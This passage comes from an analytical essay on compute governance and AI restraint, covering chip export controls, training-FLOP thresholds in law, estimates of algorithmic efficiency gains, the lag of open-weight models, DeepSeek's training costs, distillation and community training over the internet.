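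Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says its networking technology will soon link up to 100,000 in one cluster, and it plans to double the computing power of its chips with each yearly generation. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. But this is a forecast of market share, and China could reach 86% partly by refusing American chips, as it has been doing, even if it doesn't have enough of its own.

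The chip shortage may hold Chinese companies back in the meantime. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. It is hard to say how much of the existing gap comes from the controls, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for much of the time the controls have been in force, and nobody knows what they would have built with as many chips as they wanted.

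Critics also worry that the controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain sooner. Defenders reply that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. Both can be right, since a government can have a long-standing plan and still spend more on it after a rival cuts off its imports.

### A number in the law

Export controls apply to chips, but some newer laws apply to models, based on the FLOP used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 1e26 FLOP in California's law on frontier AI and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The gaming card from earlier sections would need about 3,200 years to perform 1e25 FLOP and 32,000 years to perform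 1e26. GPT-4's training took an amount between the two thresholds. The largest data centre of 2025 could have performed 1e26 FLOP in about a week.

These laws are not yet a form of restraint, because a developer may exceed the compute threshold if it meets certain duties. But a cap on training would also require measuring compute, so it matters whether training compute is a good guide to danger.

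There are good reasons to doubt that chips give governments something to enforce against. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute, and a regulator who ranked models by the compute used in their final training runs would have put GPT-5 below the older GPT-4.5. A count of training FLOP also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning systems use on each question. Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. If a government lowers the threshold to keep up, it has to supervise more and more developers.

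Sastry and his co-authors accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and that someone may find an addition to a finished model that takes little compute but greatly changes what the model can do. They would like regulators to measure capabilities directly as the science improves. But capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, whereas a developer, or a regulator who knows the cluster, can calculate the planned training compute before the run begins. Compute is therefore a sensible first filter for picking out the few projects that deserve closer attention, and regulators can then use tests to decide what happens to each model.

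This reply works well for reporting laws. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the government learns about it late but may still be able to act. The reply works less well for a halt that has to prevent every dangerous model, because even one model trained below the threshold could cause the harm the halt is meant to prevent. A cap would therefore have to be set well below the compute that anyone currently thinks is dangerous, and lowered over time.

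Some people have proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to have a licence to use large amounts of compute. Critics object that licences would protect the companies that already have them and concentrate power, and that the largest companies might shape the rules. A regulator that collects details of everyone's clusters would also be an attractive target for spies.

### From denying a rival to restraining oneself

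McGinnis doubted that a government could enforce a ban on AI even on its own residents, but governments have now kept very large quantities of chips, a key input, away from particular users. In the clearest case, Beijing held back hundreds of thousands of chips that export controls allowed its companies to buy. It wanted to help its chip industry, not slow AI down, but the border controls would work the same way if the purpose were restraint.

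We can learn much less from the controls about whether two rivals could restrain themselves together. Washington didn't need Beijing's agreement to restrict American exports. Its rules don't limit how much compute American companies can use at home, or require anyone to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Under an agreement like the one Barnett's institute has drafted, each government would have to limit its own leading companies' compute and let foreign inspectors check that it was doing so. Software that reports which country a chip is in would help to find missing chips, but wouldn't show whether a chip in a declared data centre was running a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Sastry and his co-authors discuss ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data, and to require several parties to approve a risky training run. But some of the technology for compute governance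 still needs basic research.

An export control can let some chips through and still serve its purpose if it keeps the rival a year or two behind, but a halt has to stop every project big enough to be dangerous. A halt can still miss some smuggled chips, because a few hundred scattered chips can't do the work of a large cluster. Smuggling matters when someone can collect the chips in one place and run them for months without anyone noticing.

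An agreement would in one respect be easier to enforce than export controls. The smuggled chips now go to China, whose government has no reason to help enforce American export law. If China agreed to a limit and believed that the United States was keeping to it, Chinese customs officers and electricity companies would look for the same hidden clusters as the Americans. Some other countries are already starting to collect the information this would require. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use.

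Export controls aimed at a rival may weaken the chokepoints that a later agreement would need. If China builds its own equivalents of ASML and TSMC because it can't rely on the originals, the Dutch and Taiwanese factories will no longer give anyone control of the world's chip supply. Inspectors would also need China's permission to enter its fabs. Building these equivalents will probably take years, so a government that wants to use the present supply chain for restraint has some time, but it is using part of that time for a trade conflict.

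In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a way to communicate about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, days after Washington issued its rule on rented computing. The American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits how large a model either country may train.

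China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule that same week. China has chokepoints of its own, including gallium, germanium and antimony, and its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If the two countries ever make a bargain about AI, each could therefore punish the other for breaking it. So far, this leverage has mostly given both of them a reason to find other suppliers.

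## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. To measure how quickly this happens, researchers usually choose a score on some test, work out how much compute the first model to reach it used, and see how much later models need for the same score. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, a result that first took F₀ FLOP will after t years take

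F(t) = F₀ ÷ r^t

The main estimates of r for language models range from about 3 to about 60. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 240 at the low estimate and almost 800 million at the high one.

### Fixing the score

The 44-fold gain on AlexNet that came up in the Hanson-Yudkowsky review was an early measurement of this kind. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained their own AlexNet and a series of later networks, and stopped counting when each later network matched AlexNet's accuracy. Then they multiplied:

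training compute = FLOP per image × images in one pass through the data × number of passes

The best network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much computation in each, or 44 times less computation in total. Over those seven years, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law would have made chips 11 times better in the same period.

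The result depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the choice of score can matter even more. An old network can reach an easy score with some extra compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. But it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard score, which makes better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

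For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining everything. They collected results from more than 200 models of 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law with a twist:

L = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" model size and amount of training data. Both grow every year even if the actual size and amount of data stay the same, so a 2020 model counts as larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same actual size and data. Their growth rate is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

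One estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 3 per year (interval 1.8 to 5). Larger training runs still contributed more than better methods to the overall improvement. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that turns it into an assistant or teaches it to reason.

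*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar estimates from other people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 4 a year, and one study derived a factor of about 3 from the falling price of using models.

### Three, six or sixty?

Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. One difficulty is that a test becomes useless for comparison once most models get nearly full marks, which now often takes only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using the formula

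score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, one needs models that differ in size but share a recipe, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models provided enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was

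e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate of 6 has a wide range, from 1 to 50. Taking k from Llama 2 alone gives 4, while taking it from Llama 3.1 gives 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. The central estimate therefore depends heavily on how twelve models from one company happened to behave.

The highest estimate comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett's employer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests and, for each score, draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines, which is rounded to 60 in the title. Allowing for other evidence, the author expected a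 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how little compute others need to match a capability once somebody has reached it. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues tries to isolate what better methods add to the leading models, so it excludes models that learned from a stronger one by distillation. MIRI includes them, which is reasonable because a follower can use distillation. MIRI's figure also includes improvements in training after pre-training, which the estimate of 3 didn't cover. So the jump from 3 to 16 doesn't mean that pre-training methods suddenly began to improve five times as fast.

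Some of the difference comes from weaknesses in the catch-up method. Because it looks for the model with the least compute at each level, a model whose compute has been underestimated can set the trend. An early version of the analysis found a 200-fold fall per year, mostly because the entries for a couple of models were wrong. The trend can also look too steep if the first model to reach a level used much more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to reach one level of the index, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. Little was invented in that week, yet the line for this level falls 30,000-fold a year. It stays very steep even without Grok 3.

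One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two models in particular. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the objection about those models and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, but still thought the estimate was too high. The commenter also forecast that the compute needed to reach one level of the index would fall about 13-fold over the next year. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10×, which they trusted less than their main result.

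Developers also tune new models to well-known tests, and reasoning models use more inference compute to make up for less training. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, a small Qwen3 model beat it on the index after about 7.8e23 FLOP of training, an eleventh as much, but generated about seven times as many tokens. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the two models were already close before post-training, at least on a different set of tests.

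A catch-up rate of about a factor of 10 a year looks more plausible than 3 or 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but changing the statistical assumptions can move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a small team's prospects depend a good deal on whether the best datasets are public.

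### When could one gaming card train GPT-4?

Barnett thought that control through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. GPT-4 isn't AGI, but it is a convenient model for working out how long such a fall might take. Its training would take one gaming card about 6,700 years, so the compute has to fall by that factor to fit into one year. That takes ln(6,700) ÷ ln(r) years:

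| Yearly saving (r) | Compute halves every | Years until one card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 8 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 5 |
| 16 | 3 months | 3 |
| 60 | 2 months | 2 |

The table's figures are for fixed hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computation per dollar from machine-learning GPUs doubles about every two years. If the card improved at that rate too, the 8 years would become 6, and the 2 years would hardly change.

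This extrapolates far outside the data, since none of these studies follows a capability like GPT-4's through a several-thousand-fold fall in the compute it needs. A year on the card, or about 3e21 FLOP, is enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, by the 6ND rule and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. To match GPT-4, this model would have to learn more than GPT-3 did from a third as much text. That may be possible, given how little children read, but we can't establish it by extending a trend line.

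We can at least check the early part of the extrapolation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if the compute needed had fallen 60-fold a year, training it would have taken one card-year by the spring of 2025. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index that MIRI used, and the line for a score of 20 falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. That is about 150-fold over the 28 months, which leaves roughly 1.4e23 FLOP, or 45 years on one card. Even 16-fold a year was therefore too fast for GPT-4's level. If the line kept falling 8.6-fold a year, it would reach one card-year in the spring of 2027.

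Even the 150-fold figure is probably too high. The index gives a lot of weight to newer kinds of test, such as carrying out tasks with software tools, and hardly anyone was training models for those when OpenAI built GPT-4. A newer model can therefore match GPT-4's overall score even if it is worse at some other tasks.

The time needed also depends on the starting point. If the first AGI took 1e28 FLOP to train, 500 times as much as GPT-4, reducing the compute needed to what one card can supply would take about three and a half years longer than for GPT-4 if the requirement fell sixfold each year, and nearly six years longer if it fell threefold. The whole period would start only once somebody had built that first AGI.

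### Savings that need a large computer

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they had too little data to test it, and warned that the saving might be larger at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e21. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in experiments and found that much of the past gain probably depended on scale.

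They started with a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Some improvements overlap, so multiplying their separate savings overstates the total. The product was 21.7, but the model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced.

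Gundlach and colleagues then allowed for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data and models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The total gain at small scale was still under 100-fold, whereas the estimate of about threefold a year implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Scale could account for most of the gap. Suppose the loss from an old method falls in proportion to C^(−α) as compute C grows, and the loss from a new method falls faster, in proportion to C^(−β). The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then proportional to

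C^(1 − α/β)

which gets larger as the old method's run gets larger. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, they found this pattern. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much.

They extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale cut it by 2.6. Together, these changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 per year. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total reduction.

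The experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the large numbers come from extrapolating the curves a long way. LSTMs might also do better with settings that nobody has found, since few people have tried to scale them up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. That is too confident if it rests only on experiments this small, though they are the most direct evidence so far. The paper also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough compute to use them, so somebody with a brilliant algorithmic idea and one gaming graphics card would gain very little from the idea.

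This is less reassuring about hobbyists than it first appears, because the total gain stayed under 100-fold at sizes of around 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP, which the gaming card gets through in under two minutes. In a year the card could do about a quarter of 1.3e22 FLOP, so someone willing to run one card that long could already get most of the Transformer's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient throughout when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The field could switch to Transformers only once, so a trend that includes the switch will continue only if people keep finding equally important changes.

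Without that switch, the gains they counted total about tenfold (3.7 × 2.6). Even if all of these gains came in the six years after 2017, the improvement is less than 1.5 times a year, and at that rate GPT-4's training would take more than twenty years to fit on one card. This is surely too slow as a forecast, because it leaves out better data, distillation and reasoning. But it suggests that the shorter times in the table depend on either a stronger model to learn from or another discovery like the Transformer.

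### More builders and a higher frontier

Whatever the true rate, better methods produce both the access effect and the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, so others reach the leaders' earlier capabilities while the leaders move ahead. Suppose methods become six times as efficient in a year. A hobbyist with 3e21 FLOP can then do what used to take 1.8e22, and a company with 1e26 can do what used to take 6e26. The company still has 33,000 times as much compute as the hobbyist, and its lead grows if better methods help large runs more.

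Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, according to Pilz and colleagues, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Even if so, Mosaic would only have caught up with OpenAI's 2020 model, while OpenAI was already working on GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

Followers can close the gap completely when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up. Danger may have a similar ceiling. A model good enough to help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even after a large company builds a better model.

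The company's better model is useful if it can defend people against the weaker one. It might find and fix flaws in software before criminals with weaker models exploit them. In biology the attacker may have the advantage, and some of the relevant models never took much compute. Pilz and colleagues give 1e20 FLOP, or about twelve days on the gaming card, for an early version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They worry about similar tools for designing biological molecules, though they don't call AlphaFold itself a weapon. A lead also doesn't help much if the danger is an AI that nobody can control. Even if the leading companies decided not to build it, the access effect would keep increasing the number of people who could.

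### How long would a fixed limit last?

A ban on training runs that use more than a hundredth of the compute now needed to build a dangerous model would leave a hundredfold safety margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, that margin lasts about four years. It lasts about two and a half years at a factor of 6, less than two at 16, and just over one at 60.

Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve, but if the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 a year, a limit that started at 1e24 FLOP would have to be about 1.3e20 after five years. One gaming card can do that much in 15 days, so inspectors who had begun by looking for data centres would by then be looking for gaming computers. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the limit after five years would be a little over what one card can do in a year, which isn't much easier to enforce.

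These rates, however, come from a period without restraint, when thousands of researchers had more compute to work with every year. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues allows a rough guess at what would change if training runs stopped growing. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. With compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, though the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. So if every developer obeyed a fixed limit on the size of runs and research otherwise carried on, models might still improve at about half the recent pace. At that pace, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years.

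A cap on compute would probably slow research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could slow progress in algorithms because many improvements help only in large runs, and researchers can't recognise them without trying them at scale. Some new methods might even do worse than old ones in small experiments. Followers would also catch up more slowly once they had learned what they could from the strongest existing models and nobody was training stronger ones. A cap would therefore last longer than the table suggests if everyone obeyed it, but not if it let the leaders continue.

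Pilz and colleagues expect that during a long pause, more and more groups would become able to build the forbidden models. They think preventing this might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even these might not fully work. Whoever set the limit would also have to keep measuring how fast the required compute was falling. To do that, they would need to know how much compute the best new models had used, which the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing.

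## Can small groups follow the leaders without a large cluster of their own?

The last section's estimates cover the compute needed to train a model again after somebody has shown that it can exist. But a group that comes second can often avoid most of that training by downloading finished weights, training its own model on a stronger model's answers, copying an idea, or pooling computers with strangers. If these methods work well, limits on large clusters constrain fewer people than they seem to, unless somebody can block the methods too.

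### How far behind are the free models?

Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

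The true lag is probably longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Its private results may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

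In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put these models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch measured the lag differently, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

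A model with a good general score can still be further behind the leaders in a particular skill. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, rivals the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested it and found it far behind those models on offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

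The best open models are too big for one gaming card, but smaller ones aren't far behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer because developers of small models often tune them to particular tests. The finding concerns only running a model, and the card's owner still depends on a company to train that model on a large cluster and give it away.

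Those companies are hardly small groups. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8e24 FLOP, or more than 1,800 years of computing on the gaming card from earlier sections. That is about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, yet K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

The supply of open weights depends on a few developers, who can change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but his company later moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Governments could also restrict releases, though the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught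 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, restrictions would need Beijing's support to have much effect.

Regulators cannot recall a model once people have copies of it. AISI points out that those people can also remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ones. The lag is only a few months, which gives a hospital little time to replace its software.

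### What did $5.6 million buy?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025, both with open weights. Many people heard that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $5.6 million, and technology shares fell sharply. The idea that a small team could build AGI with little compute seemed plausible again.

The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company used 2.788 million hours of computing on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. We can check whether this is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

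- training compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP
- chip time: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1e10 seconds
- speed per chip: 3.3e24 ÷ 1e10 ≈ 3.3e14 FLOP/s

That is about a third of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large run, so there is no reason to think DeepSeek invented the figure. But the figure covers only the training of V3 itself. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and also salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of owning the machines.

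DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about two months. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a cluster of that size costs tens of millions, not counting the building. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips. The V3 technical report lists roughly 200 contributors. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, so if all 200 worked full-time at that rate, their pay would total $20 million to $40 million a year.

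People who took DeepSeek as proof that small teams can compete were citing a real result. V3 scores 133 on Epoch's index, against 126 for the first GPT-4, and it took less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the lowest of the main estimates in the previous section, it falls about sevenfold in 21 months. It was therefore predictable that some developer would achieve much of this saving, but surprising that a Chinese company under export controls did.

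R1 was the more impressive achievement. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 4e24 FLOP and guesses 4e25 for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled on some tests. But DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. It appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

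Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, followers now get much closer to the leaders in practice than DeepSeek did in 2025.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a developer can stay near the frontier without being one of the very largest spenders. It gives little support to Yudkowsky's idea that AGI could be built in a basement, because training V3 on a single gaming card would have taken about a thousand years. V3 was trained on a cluster of about 2,000 chips, so an inspector looking for clusters of that size would have had the right target.

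### The price of the last step

The cheapest reasoning models of early 2025 cost far less than R1, and almost nothing next to OpenAI's. DeepSeek made several by distillation. It took existing Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and trained them further on about 800,000 of R1's worked answers, or around 4 billion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that material takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7e20 FLOP

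The gaming card could do this much arithmetic in three months, if the model fitted in its memory. The trained model scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere then used far less compute to make s1, training a Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and was followed by headlines about a reasoning model for under $50.

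Both projects began with a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained. That training took around 3.6e24 FLOP, nearly five thousand times the compute used for DeepSeek's last step. This estimate is scaled up from Epoch's figure for a smaller model in the same series. Each project also needed a teacher model trained by another large developer. A group with $50 could add the last step because at least one large company had paid for everything before it and let others use the result.

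A small model can learn only so much from a larger one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on the AIME mathematics test fell to 28.9%, and the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 71.5% to 33.8%. The small model still scored 83.9% on an easier mathematics test. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and a follower has to pay for that itself.

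Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a model with broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for a single narrow skill. This difference matters for what restraint is meant to prevent, because distillation may help someone who wants assistance with one dangerous task more than someone who wants an AGI.

American companies have complained that competitors distil their models without permission. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each had 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, that makes 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports similar complaints from Google. These companies have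 an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying, and some people suspect that American models have learned from DeepSeek's too. Still, Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model.

The leading companies could block much of this route, at the cost of some sales, by refusing suspicious customers or keeping their strongest models for selected ones. But they can't stop anyone from learning from open-weight models, so every follower can also learn from each strong open release.

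Ideas are harder to withhold than answers, because a successful product shows rivals what to aim for. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release and before the full method was public. Epoch AI estimates that their program, RoseTTAFold, took 1.4e21 FLOP, which the gaming card could perform in less than six months. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Language models need much more compute, and a team that knows roughly what to do still has to run experiments. MiniMax and the company behind GLM use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

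Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute by finding ways to use less of it, though it doesn't rule this out. Epoch accepts that a shortage of chips pushes companies towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced some good ones. But the leaders can copy these ideas, and they have the staff and chips to get more out of them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and the GLM developer combined. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

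### Training over the internet

Many small groups might still match a large one by pooling their computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In the first, a large company may spread one training run over several of its own data centres, mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. This would require a very rich developer with enormous data centres, so it doesn't help small groups. The second is community training, in which independent participants contribute computers over ordinary internet connections.

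Slow internet connections are the main difficulty. In normal training, the chips exchange corrections to the whole model after every small batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Community projects therefore let each participant train alone for a while before sharing a compressed summary of what changed. The resulting model is somewhat worse for the same amount of compute. Going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that ten thousand participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

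The largest community training run with published totals is probably Covenant-72B, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could join or leave, and a scoring system on a blockchain selected which contributions to use. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. There were about 20 participants, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), so this was a group of small companies or well-equipped enthusiasts rather than thousands of people with gaming cards.

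Applying the 6ND rule to its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens gives about 4.8e23 FLOP. The table compares this with other runs, using Epoch's figures for the models trained in data centres.

| Model | Where its developers trained it | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one card at 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 6e22 | 19 years |
| Consilience 40B | over the internet | 2.9e23 | 90 years |
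| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8e23 | 150 years |
| Llama 2 70B | data centre | 8.1e23 | 260 years |
| DeepSeek V3 | data centre | 3.3e24 | 1,000 years |
| GPT-5 | data centre | 6.6e25 (speculative) | 21,000 years |
| Grok 4 | data centre | 5e26 (speculative) | 160,000 years |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It correctly answered 67.1% of the questions on a broad exam-style test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, and did slightly worse on several other tests. So in March 2026 the community was more than two and a half years behind in quality and about a factor of a thousand behind in compute.

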